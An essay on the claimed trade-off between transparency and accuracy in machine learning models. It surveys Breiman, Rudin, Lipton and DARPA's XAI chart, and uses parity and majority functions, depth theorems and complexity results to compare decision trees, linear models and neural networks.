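# Transparency and Learning Power in Machine Learning Models: Is There a Trade-off?

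## The ranking of learning models by transparency, and what it claims

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. It takes inputs, such as the size and age of a flat, and returns an output, such as a price. Some models are short enough to print on a card and check by hand. Others consist of millions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell from reading them why an input leads to a particular output. Researchers have long ranked the common kinds of model by transparency, from linear models and decision trees at the transparent end to neural networks at the opaque end, and many have added that the opaque ones learn more. This supposed exchange is usually called the accuracy–interpretability trade-off.

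A hospital or court that insists on a model its staff can check will have to accept more errors if the trade-off is real. If it isn't, opaque models need some justification other than accuracy. The question is harder to test than it looks, because "transparent" and "learns more" each have several meanings, and people who assert the trade-off have made quite different claims under the same name.

### The models in the ranking

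Take the flat again, with two inputs: floor area in square metres and the age of the building in years. (The numbers that follow are invented.) A model class is the set of functions a learning method can choose from. In the class of linear models, every function is a weighted sum of the inputs, for instance

price = 20,000 + 3,000 × area − 500 × age.

Training sets the three numbers that make up the whole model. Anyone can see from them that each extra year lowers the price by 500, whatever the size of the flat.

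A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the area is above 70 and, if so, whether the building is more than 40 years old. Each path of answers ends in a leaf that holds a price. Training selects the questions, thresholds and prices, which together are everything the tree has learned. Unlike in the linear model, the price can depend on age for large flats only.

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the weights with curves:

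price = b + f₁(area) + f₂(age).

Training fits the curves f₁ and f₂, which the computer can store as lists of values. The curve for age might fall for forty years and then rise because older buildings have charm. A reader can plot each curve to see the full effect of that input. The effect of age cannot depend on area unless someone adds a term that combines the two.

An ensemble combines the outputs of many models. A random forest, for example, may contain a hundred decision trees, and its answer is the average of the prices they predict. Each tree is built with some randomness, since the program considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each question. Each tree is as easy to read as it would be on its own, but what the forest has learned is in the average of all the trees, not in any single one.

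A neural network passes the inputs through layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple bend, often by turning negative results into zero:

h = max(0, 0.05 × area + 0.1 × age − 8).

For a flat of 60 square metres in a 20-year-old building, h is 0, and for one of 100 square metres in a 60-year-old building, it is 3. The network then computes the price as a weighted sum of many such units, or passes their values to further layers. h is a learned feature, which means that it isn't a column in the data and nobody gave it a name. The network stores what it has learned in its weights. A patient reader could work out what h contributes in a network with two inputs and a handful of units, but can't understand a network that takes photographs as inputs and has millions of weights by reading the weights one by one.

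Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), used in game-playing programs, fits this ranking poorly because it is a planning method and by itself stores little from one decision to the next. It plans by building a tree of simulated continuations.

### What "transparent" can mean

Transparency, often called "interpretability", is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a persistent critic of the idea that transparency and learning power trade off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that people call a model a black box either because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. Only the first kind is relevant to the trade-off, and publishing every parameter of such a model does not make it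 transparent.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into properties that a model can have separately. One of these, simulatability, applies to the model as a whole and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. This can be read as following a single prediction or as grasping the entire model. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions for any one prediction, so a clerk could apply it in a minute, although nobody could hold all of it in mind.

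A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own, as does a tree node labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, even if its formula is short.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's terms, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning. Such a guarantee is useful, but it has little to do with what a doctor or a judge wants to know about a finished model, and most arguments about the trade-off depend on simulatability and decomposability.

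No model class guarantees any of these properties. Lipton thought that a deep tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanations, such as verbal justifications and heat maps over images, which people produce after a model is trained. These explanations may be informative without showing how the model computes anything, and they don't make an opaque model transparent.

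### What "learning more" can mean

One meaning is expressive power, the range of functions a model class can represent at a given size. The linear model above cannot represent a price that falls with age and then rises, but the GAM can.

Greater expressive power does not by itself bring accuracy on new data, which is what most people who compare models measure. A tree with one leaf for every flat in the training set reproduces every known price and may do badly on the next flat to come onto the market. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives a more exact illustration, from Vladimir Vapnik's work on support vector machines. These separate two groups of cases with a flat surface, placed as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Where no flat surface will do, one can add products of the inputs as further inputs; with 30 original variables, the products up to the fourth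 degree make about 40,000. Add enough of them and separation is always possible. Vapnik's bound on the expected error is

E[error on new cases] ≤ E[number of support vectors] / (N − 1),

where N is the number of training cases and the support vectors are the cases nearest to the surface, which fix its position. Their number grows as the added inputs multiply, so the guarantee weakens just as the class becomes able to fit anything. It need not weaken disastrously. On handwritten ZIP code digits, fourth-degree products were enough for full separation, and the error on test cases was 4.1%.

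"Learning more" can also mean storing more knowledge about the world, across all the questions one could ask a model. Two models may predict loan defaults equally well even though one consists of three rules and the other of a thousand. Learning the contents of an encyclopedia doesn't in itself make a model better at pricing flats. Accuracy on one task is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has stored, and someone who claims that neural networks "know more" than decision trees may mean something that no such test measures.

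### From the Occam dilemma to DARPA's chart

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician, helped invent CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and later developed random forests. In his 2001 paper he tried to persuade fellow statisticians, whom he thought too attached to simple equations, to judge models by how well they predict. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability. In the late 1970s he had studied delays in Colorado criminal trials and shown a large tree to a group of the state's judges. One split singled out "District N" for its long delays. Breiman did not comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

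But Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction. He compared a single CART tree with a random forest on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on all ten. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% for classifying breast tumours, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since it is hopeless to trace how a hundred trees arrive at a majority vote. Breiman called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better, because accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. He added that the dilemma disappears for a statistician with a clear goal, because he believed that an accurate opaque model gives more reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs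 than a simple model that fits poorly.

Breiman's figures are good evidence that forests beat CART trees, but weaker evidence about decision trees in general. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree overall, so a mediocre CART tree does not show that no good tree exists. She also suspects that by "simple" Breiman meant little more than linear models and CART trees, which leaves out the GAM. That omission matters because in a linear model, the estimated risk that someone will reoffend has to change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas a GAM can let it fall and then level off.

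Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed in a comment on Breiman's paper. He wrote that one of the firm's scorecards, which simply add up points for an applicant's characteristics, had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that the case was an exception.

In 2003 T. W. Schultz and M. T. D. Cronin, who worked on predicting the toxicity of chemicals, turned a similar idea into a chart. Luke Muehlhauser describes it in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The chart plotted methods, including neural networks and multiple linear regression, by transparency and "robustness", meaning flexibility and usefulness on a wide variety of problems and data sets. The most robust methods tended to be the least transparent. But usefulness across many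 problems differs from accuracy on a given one, so the chart cannot simply count as a second confirmation of Breiman.

Nusser (2009), whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, again compared transparency with accuracy. Citing earlier work, Nusser presented it as already known that support vector machines and neural networks predict well but are usually hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually limited in performance. Nusser was writing about safety engineering, where experts distrust black boxes even when they score well on the available data, because nobody can prove that the models will behave correctly on every possible input.

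Muehlhauser summarised this as "one common view" and extended it beyond learning, saying that logic-based systems tend to be more transparent than statistical ones, with exceptions. He then raised three open questions, which have held up better than the summary.

- How does transparency change with scale? A logical system of 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and their probabilistic links) with 200 nodes, but it is not obvious that the same holds for 100,000 rules against 100,000 nodes.
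- Do the categories predict transparency at all, given that in principle one can express the same probabilistic picture of the world in either form?
- How much of a system's transparency belongs to the system, and how much to the user interface through which people inspect it?

All of them cast doubt on the habit of reading off a model's transparency from the name of its class.

The ranking then became part of a US government programme. On 10 August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, invited proposals for work on explainable AI. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and states that the highest performers, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable. A day later the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), included a now-famous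 chart in his slides for prospective bidders, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The chart has prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, and shows some fifteen names, including deep learning, random forests, Bayesian belief nets and decision trees, but not GAMs. A label marks the explainability as "notional".

Later DARPA versions kept the chart but described it more cautiously. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension, called the chart a notional graph, and renamed its vertical axis "learning performance". Turek's 2021 DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still showed the chart, now with the note "circa 2016". DARPA did not treat the ordering as fixed, because it was funding techniques to make models more explainable while keeping performance high.

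Rudin reprinted the chart in 2018 and called it fictional in the caption. No data went into it, and its axes have no units. She questioned whether it would be fair to compare CART, an algorithm from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She also pointed out that one can always manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops. Her later talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, shows the chart with "phony baloney" written next to it.

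As criticism of the chart this seems to me unanswerable in substance, and DARPA's own "notional" comes close to conceding it.

But a chart without data leaves the trade-off untested, not refuted. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and five co-authors, goes further and claims there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off when the whole process of turning data into knowledge is considered, including the rounds in which analysts inspect a model and repair the data. Rudin's positive argument is based largely on noise in the outcomes.

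### Three claims under one name

Some of this quarrel is about facts, and some of it comes from running together claims of very different strength.

According to the ranking, less transparent model classes tend to be more accurate. This claim describes a tendency, so Hoadley's scorecard does not refute it. Supporting it would require comparing many methods on many data sets, with both the transparent and the less transparent models trained competently. Transparency would also have to be measured, because assigning it by class name assumes part of the answer. The claim would fail if accuracy were unrelated to transparency over a broad sample of tasks, or related only because the transparent methods were decades older.

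According to the gap claim, the best transparent model for a given task is less accurate than the best opaque one. "Best" can only mean the best anyone has trained so far, so every gap is provisional. Rudin's talk describes a competition to predict loan repayment from the records of about 10,000 applicants. The best black box reached 73% accuracy, and a six-question model from IBM reached 71.8%. If IBM's model had been the only transparent entry, the data would have shown a gap of 1.2 points. But Rudin's own team entered a two-layer additive model that reached 73.8%. Its lead of 0.8 points is too small to prove much in favor of transparent models, but the gap claim requires the opaque model to lead, and on these data it did not.

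The necessity claim is that no transparent model could match the best opaque one, whatever the effort. Write err(f) for the error of a model f on new data, and let O be the best opaque model and T the best transparent model that anyone has trained. The gap claim then says

err(T) > err(O),

while the necessity claim says

err(f) > err(O) for every transparent f,

including all those that nobody has built. Benchmarks cannot establish this. Repeated failure by skilled people who really tried would make it more likely, but to settle it someone would need a proof, for instance that every model below a certain size must get some share of the cases wrong. A single transparent model that matches O is enough to refute it for that task.

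Such a proof requires a fixed standard of transparency, and the answer depends heavily on the standard chosen. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. By that standard, it is easy to believe that any task that calls for thousands of unrelated facts needs a black box. If a model only has to be decomposable, a very large one might count as transparent, provided that each of its parts has a meaning. In 2018 Rudin allowed that some application might require a complete black box, but said that she had not met one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. Much of the work in those fields uses tabular data, whose columns already have a meaning, so her experience there is weaker evidence about images, sound or text.

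As worded, all three claims are about accuracy. The same questions apply to expressive power, where theorems can sometimes settle them, and to stored knowledge, where the issue is how short a complete description of that knowledge could be.

An opaque model can also become transparent without any change in its accuracy. Muehlhauser's question about interfaces is relevant here. If researchers find tools that let a person decompose a trained network, that network becomes a transparent model that matches O, and the necessity claim fails for that task without anyone training a new model.

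## What each class of model can represent, and at what size

Expressive power depends only on the model class, not on the data or the training method. Two functions of 11 bits are enough to compare the classes. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are ones, and otherwise 0. Majority is 1 if at least six of the bits are ones, and otherwise 0. Anyone can compute either function by counting the ones, and there are only 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible inputs.

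### Parity and majority

A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2,048 leaves to compute the parity of 11 bits. If the path to a leaf skipped a bit, two inputs that differ only in that bit would reach the same leaf and get the same answer, although one has an odd number of ones and the other an even number. So every path must test all 11 bits, which gives the tree 2¹¹ leaves. Similarly, an if-then rule that concludes "odd" must mention every bit, so it covers only one input, and covering all the odd inputs takes 1,024 rules.

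A linear regression fitted to all 2,048 inputs by least squares gives every bit a coefficient of zero. When the first bit is 0, exactly half of the 1,024 settings of the other bits give an odd total, and the same is true when it is 1, so average parity is ½ either way. Since the bits vary independently over the full list, a bit's coefficient is the difference between these two averages, and the fitted model predicts ½ for every input. A GAM makes the same predictions, because a curve over an input with two possible values is just two numbers, which a linear term can already fit. Adding terms that combine up to ten bits changes nothing, since parity stays balanced as long as one bit is free to vary.

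Many ensembles of trees cannot compute the parity of 11 bits for the same reason. If each tree asks at most ten questions on any path, every leaf leaves at least one bit free, so no weighted sum of the trees' outputs is correlated with parity. Applying a cut-off to the sum doesn't help, because a sum that was above the cut-off for exactly the odd inputs would be correlated with parity. This holds for any number of such trees, although a single tree with 11 questions per path can compute parity.

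A neural network needs only 11 hidden threshold units, which output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a set value and 0 when it doesn't. Let unit k check whether there are at least k ones:

hₖ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁ ≥ k, and otherwise 0.

The output is h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … + h₁₁. With three ones in the input, the first three units are on, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four ones, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

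Majority suits the linear model much better. The model can give each bit a weight of 1 and output "yes" if the sum is at least 6. Least squares finds an equivalent model, which gives every bit the coefficient 252/1,024 (about 0.246) and reproduces majority exactly with a cut-off at ½.

A decision tree needs 924 leaves to compute the majority of 11 bits. An input with exactly six ones must reach a leaf whose path tests all six, because changing an untested one to 0 would change the majority but not the leaf. Two such inputs can't share a leaf, since the six ones on its path fix where all the ones are. There are 462 ways to place six ones among 11 bits, so the tree needs at least 462 leaves for "yes". By the same reasoning, the inputs with exactly six zeros require at least 462 leaves for "no". A tree that stops as soon as it has found six ones or six zeros has exactly 924 leaves.

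A linear threshold model can't compute whether two bits differ, an example used in the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026). No straight line separates the two inputs whose bits differ from the two whose bits match. A neural network can compute the function with two hidden units, one for "at least one is on" and one for "not both are on". A decision tree needs four leaves.

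| Function of 11 bits | Decision tree | Linear threshold model | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the first two bits differ? | 4 leaves | impossible | 2 threshold units |
| Parity | 2,048 leaves | impossible | 11 threshold units |
| Majority | 924 leaves | 11 equal weights | 1 threshold unit |

So the classes cannot be ranked in a single order. Trees can represent functions that linear models cannot, but they need hundreds of leaves for some functions that can be written as a one-line linear model.

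Neural networks can represent both linear threshold models and trees without becoming much larger. A linear threshold model is a network without a hidden layer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to copy any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a network, gate by gate. With the bend from the first section, max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND. A tree over bits is a circuit of this kind, so a network never has to be much larger than the tree it replaces.

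But the extra power does not reduce transparency here. Each of the parity network's 11 hidden units has a plain meaning, "at least k ones", and a person could check all 11 far sooner than a tree's 2,048 leaves. The size of the tree also depends on its input columns. If one column gives the number of ones, a tree needs 12 leaves for parity and two for majority.

### Universal approximation

The usual theoretical argument for the power of neural networks is a theorem that George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Cybenko's proof covered units with S-shaped activation functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar recount that Leshno and colleagues extended the result in 1993 to any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

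A sum of threshold units can approximate a function f of a single input between 0 and 1 to within an error of ε, provided f never changes faster than C per unit of input. We divide the interval into m = C/ε equal steps and place a threshold unit at the start of each. The first unit's weight is the starting value of f, and each later unit's weight is the change in f since the start of the previous step. The sum of the units is a staircase that stays within C/m = ε of f. For C = 5 and ε = 0.01, this takes 500 units.

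A tree with 500 leaves can represent the same staircase as the network, and so can a lookup table with 500 rows. Unlike linear models and GAMs, all three are universal approximators, so universal approximation is no reason to prefer a neural network to a large tree.

It also puts no useful limit on size. The proof for several inputs divides the input space into cells of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units, where d is the number of inputs. With δ = 0.1, two inputs need about 100 units and twenty inputs need about 10²⁰. A network of that size is in effect a lookup table, and nobody will ever have enough data to fill it in. In practice, the important property of a class is which functions it can represent with few parts.

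A theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, from the 1950s, shows how little it can mean that a model has readable parts. Any continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, has the exact form

f(x) = Σ ψ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,d}(x_d) ), summed over q = 1, …, 2d + 1,

where every φ and ψ is a continuous curve of one variable. The expression in brackets is a GAM without its constant. For two inputs, one can therefore build any continuous function from five GAMs, by passing the output of each through one more curve and adding the results. A reader could plot all 15 curves. The inner ones are generally not smooth, however, and the plots need not tell anyone what the function does. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a recent design that trains such curves, take their name from this theorem. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, it is still open how they compare with ordinary networks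 in accuracy for a given number of parameters.

### What depth adds

Networks with many layers can represent some functions with far fewer units than networks with few layers. The standard example starts from a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Three units compute it:

τ(x) = max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)).

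Feeding the output into another copy of τ doubles the number of peaks. Twenty copies take 60 units and produce a sawtooth graph with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 straight pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one change of slope, so the network needs at least 1,048,575 units to produce the same graph.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, turned this into a theorem about approximation. For every whole number k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ max(0, ·) units can approximate with an average error below 1/64 over the unit cube. The same is true of boosted trees, which add up the weighted outputs of many trees, if they have at most 2^(k³) nodes in total. For k = 3, a network of 93 units computes a function that boosted trees with 134 million nodes cannot approximate that closely.

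The proof counts how often a function crosses the value ½. Adding units to a layer adds crossings, while adding layers multiplies them. If a deep network's function crosses far more often than a shallower network's, then on most stretches where the shallower network's function stays on one side of ½, the deep network's function crosses repeatedly, so the two are on opposite sides about half the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which a network with only on the order of L² layers computes a function that no network with L layers and 2ᴸ units can approximate well.

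*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers can reproduce exactly any network made of max(0, ·) units, however deep. One hidden layer is not enough even to compute the largest of three numbers. The result disproves an earlier conjecture by Hertrich and three other colleagues that computing the largest of n numbers takes about log₂ n hidden layers. However, the theorem allows unlimited width, so depth beyond two layers can still save units, even though it adds no new functions. By Telgarsky's count, a sawtooth built from 60 copies of τ takes 180 units in a deep network but would need more than a million in a network with two hidden layers.

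How much these theorems matter for the trade-off depends on whether real tasks resemble the sawtooth. Mukherjee and Talukdar think that vision, language and speech have a layered structure that deep networks mirror, which is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The sawtooth also has a short, complete description: stretch the interval to twice its length, fold it in half, and repeat 20 times. Description length, the length of the shortest description in any language, is a separate measure from model size. A person with the right building blocks can fully understand a function that no tree of reasonable size can represent.

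### Representing is not learning

That a class contains a good model does not mean that training will find it. Parity is the classic case. Suppose that the target is the parity of some unknown subset S of n bits, written as y_S = +1 for even and −1 for odd. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly nudges each weight w in the direction that reduces the error. For half the average squared error of a network f, the slope with respect to w is

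E[f · ∂f/∂w] − E[y_S · ∂f/∂w],

where E stands for the average over all inputs.

Only the second term depends on S, so it is the slope's only signal about the target. The functions y_S for the 2ⁿ possible subsets are uncorrelated with each other, like axes at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squares of their second terms add up to the average of (∂f/∂w)². For a typical subset, the squared signal is therefore only 1/2ⁿ of that average. With 11 bits, the signal is about 1/45 of the typical size of ∂f/∂w, which is weak but usable. With 50 bits, it is about one part in 33 million, too small to detect through the random error from estimating the slope on a finite batch of examples.

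The obstacle is the training method. The data are sufficient, because parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a program that solves linear equations can usually recover S from slightly more than n correctly labelled examples. The model class is also sufficient, since n threshold units can represent any of these targets. CART, the usual method of growing trees, has the same problem. It picks the question that best separates the answers, but if S contains more than one bit, every possible first question leaves half the cases on each side odd and half even.

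A transparent model is sometimes harder to find than a less readable equivalent. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) uses an example from learning theory, rules of the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each A is a list of conditions on n bits that must all hold. Such a rule is short and readable. Yet no algorithm can learn these rules in a reasonable time and give its answer in the same form, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable. Learning becomes feasible if the answer can take another form. Any such rule can be rewritten as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w", where u, v and w are each a bit or its negation. A simple algorithm can learn that list. With 11 bits, there are 22³ = 10,648 candidate conditions.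 This approach needs more examples, and the result is much harder to read.

The necessity claim is false in this example because the short rule is exactly as accurate as the long list. A gap could still persist as long as nobody has the computing time to find the short rule.

### The restriction argument

One argument for the trade-off doesn't depend on the class of model. Let H be all the models under consideration and H_I the ones that people judge interpretable. Since H_I is a subset of H, the best model in H_I cannot have a lower training loss than the best in H. The same holds for any subset of H, such as the models whose third weight is a prime number, so the result follows from restricting the choice of models and has nothing to do with transparency.

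The argument also requires that one class contain the other, which is not the case for most pairs in the ranking. For example, trees do not contain linear threshold models of similar size, and a forest limited to ten questions per path does not contain the single tree that computes parity.

Where it does apply, it concerns only the training data. Dziugaite and her colleagues split the error on new cases into two parts:

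error of the trained model = error of the best model in the class + distance of the trained model from that best.

Statisticians call the first part the approximation error and the second the estimation error. Restricting the class can only raise the approximation error or leave it alone. The estimation error comes from fitting accidents of the training sample, as the tree with one leaf for every flat does. Dziugaite and colleagues bound it with a standard result. If training picks the model with the fewest errors on m cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimation error is at most on the order of

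√((V + log(1/δ)) / m),

where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The interpretable part of a class never has a larger V than the whole.

An invented example shows how the amount of training data can change which class of model has the lower error. The best opaque model has an error of 8%, but training on 1,000 cases produces one with an error 6 points higher. The best transparent model has an error of 10%, and training on the same number of cases adds 1 point. The transparent model therefore has the lower error, 11% against 14%. If both estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, training on 10,000 cases gives the opaque model an error of 9.9% and the transparent one 10.3%. The opaque model now has the lower error, although neither class has changed.

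Dziugaite and her colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. When the amount of data far exceeds the VC dimension of the larger class, restricting the choice to a smaller class cannot help much, and it hurts if it excludes the good models. With moderate data, the restriction may improve accuracy. They add that when the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. If only the larger, opaque class contains such a model, this faster rate may outweigh the advantage of the smaller class.

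The paper treats interpretability as a yes-or-no judgment that people make without looking at the training data, and it assumes that training finds the model with the fewest training errors. Its bounds describe the worst case, and a particular trained model can do much better than its class would suggest. The paper therefore does not predict which model will perform best on a given task. It does show that we can't infer that a class is less accurate just because it contains fewer models. The same model can also have a readable and an unreadable form, in which case requiring the readable one does not reduce accuracy.

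*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) also treats interpretability as a constraint, and concludes that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models (the Rashomon set) contains no interpretable one. This kind of theory doesn't determine how large that set tends to be, which depends on the data.

### The cost of answering questions about a model

So far transparency has meant little more than small size. Barceló and colleagues tried to measure it by the computing time needed to answer questions about a model's decisions. The majority model, applied to an input with eight ones, can illustrate these questions.

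- What is the smallest number of inputs one would have to change to get a different answer? Here it is three.
- Which inputs are enough to guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? Here any six of the ones will do. Such a set is a sufficient reason.
- If one fixes some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? With three bits fixed at 1, it is 219 out of 256.

For each question, they determined how the worst-case difficulty grows with the size of the model. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Nobody knows a fast method for problems complete for NP or coNP, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. They believe problems complete for Σ₂ᵖ or #P are even harder.

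| Question | Decision trees | Linear threshold models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the answer | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count of "yes" completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every question is at least as hard for networks as for trees and linear models, which supports the folk ranking. Between trees and linear models, again, neither is easier on every question. For a linear model, one can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the inputs by how strongly they favour the current answer and taking them from the top of the list, but this method does not work for trees. Counting is easy for trees and hard for linear models, but only because the weights may have very many digits. It is also easy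 for linear models whose weights are small whole numbers, as in the majority model.

The paper also shows that the first question is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, under a further unproven assumption and for weights without too many digits.

In these results, "fast" is relative to the size of the model, so a fast method may still have to go through a large object, such as the parity tree with its 2,048 leaves. The 11-unit network belongs to a class that is hard to analyze in the worst case, but a laptop can try all 2,048 inputs in an instant. Some of the difficulty comes from the function itself, since the only sufficient reason for any parity answer is the complete input, whichever class the model comes from. Barceló and colleagues say that they study worst cases, that their results depend on the choice of questions, and that they have not measured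 what people understand.

Later work has extended this approach, with less tidy results. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) applies it to a model's overall logic as well as its single decisions, for trees, linear models and networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that several kinds of explanation are fast to compute for ensembles with only a few trees, but that using only a few linear models does not have the same benefit. This counts against treating all ensembles as equally opaque. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyses trees and rule lists, and questions the assumption that models with fully accessible workings must be easy to explain. For explanations that involve probabilities, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) stresses that the difficulty can vary greatly with the distribution of the inputs, so a model's class alone does not determine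 how hard it is to explain in this way, even in theory.

### When a small tree is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a small decision tree can approximate a complicated classifier. They ask how deep a tree built from a fixed set of simple yes-or-no questions must be to match a given concept to within an error ε. A tree of that depth must exist for every possible distribution of cases.

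The paper's example is the task of telling whether a point in the plane lies inside a disk. If a tree can test only whether a point is to the left or right of a vertical line, it can't distinguish points directly above one another, however deep it is. If it can test against any straight line, it can get as close as one likes, but the depth required has no limit, because the more the cases crowd around the edge of the disk, the more lines the tree needs to follow the curve. Now suppose that no cases fall in a thin ring just outside the disk. A polygon drawn within the ring then separates inside from outside without error. If the ring is one tenth as wide as the disk's radius, a regular octagon is enough, so the tree needs at most eight tests for any point.

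If the set of questions has finite VC dimension, the main theorem shows that every concept falls into one of three cases: trees cannot approximate it, trees can approximate it but no function of ε bounds their depth, or a single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε. No concept therefore requires a depth that is bounded for each ε but grows as ε shrinks.

The proof starts from the assumption that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d does better than guessing by a fixed margin. It follows that, for any finite sample, a majority vote of r such trees classifies every point correctly, where r does not depend on the sample size or the target error. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree of depth at most r × d.

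The tree may also be enormous. Twenty trees with eight leaves each become one tree with up to 8²⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁸. A fixed depth can still be large, and the theory does not cover how to find the tree or how much data that would take. In practice people try to find one by distillation, which means training a tree to imitate a network, and only experiments can show how well that works on a given task. The theorem does not distinguish between functions of 11 bits, because a tree that tests every bit can compute any of them exactly. They all fall in the favourable case, including parity, which needs 2,048 leaves.

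## Whether broad knowledge must be complex

Some people argue that any system with broad knowledge of the world must be large and hard to read, whatever class of model it is. If they are right, transparency trades off against knowledge, and switching to another class of model would not avoid this.

The simplest argument that broad knowledge must be complex comes from *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong. Byrnes asks whether the programmers of a generally intelligent system would write facts such as "tyres are usually black" into its source code. If they did, the code would be longer than any ever written, because there are many types of tyre, not all of them are black, and the black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. He thinks this length alone would make the code basically inscrutable, and points to Cyc, a decades-long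 attempt to write down common sense by hand. If the programmers leave such facts out, they have to write a learning algorithm that finds them. That algorithm may be short and clear but still produce a very large model, as happened with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights.

A readable learning algorithm does not guarantee a readable model. CART and gradient descent are both simple enough to teach in an afternoon, but CART may produce a tree with ten questions, while gradient descent may produce billions of numbers. The argument for a trade-off therefore depends on whether a model with broad knowledge must be long, and whether a long model must be unreadable.

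### Description length

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }.

Here |q| is the length of program q, and U is a fixed universal computer, meaning it can run any program. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length because a one-line program can print it. The first million binary digits of √2 also have a tiny description length, although they look random.

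A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a description length close to a million bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of all n-bit strings can have such a program. With k = 10, fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. No program can compute the description length K of every string, but a compression program such as ZIP gives an upper limit.

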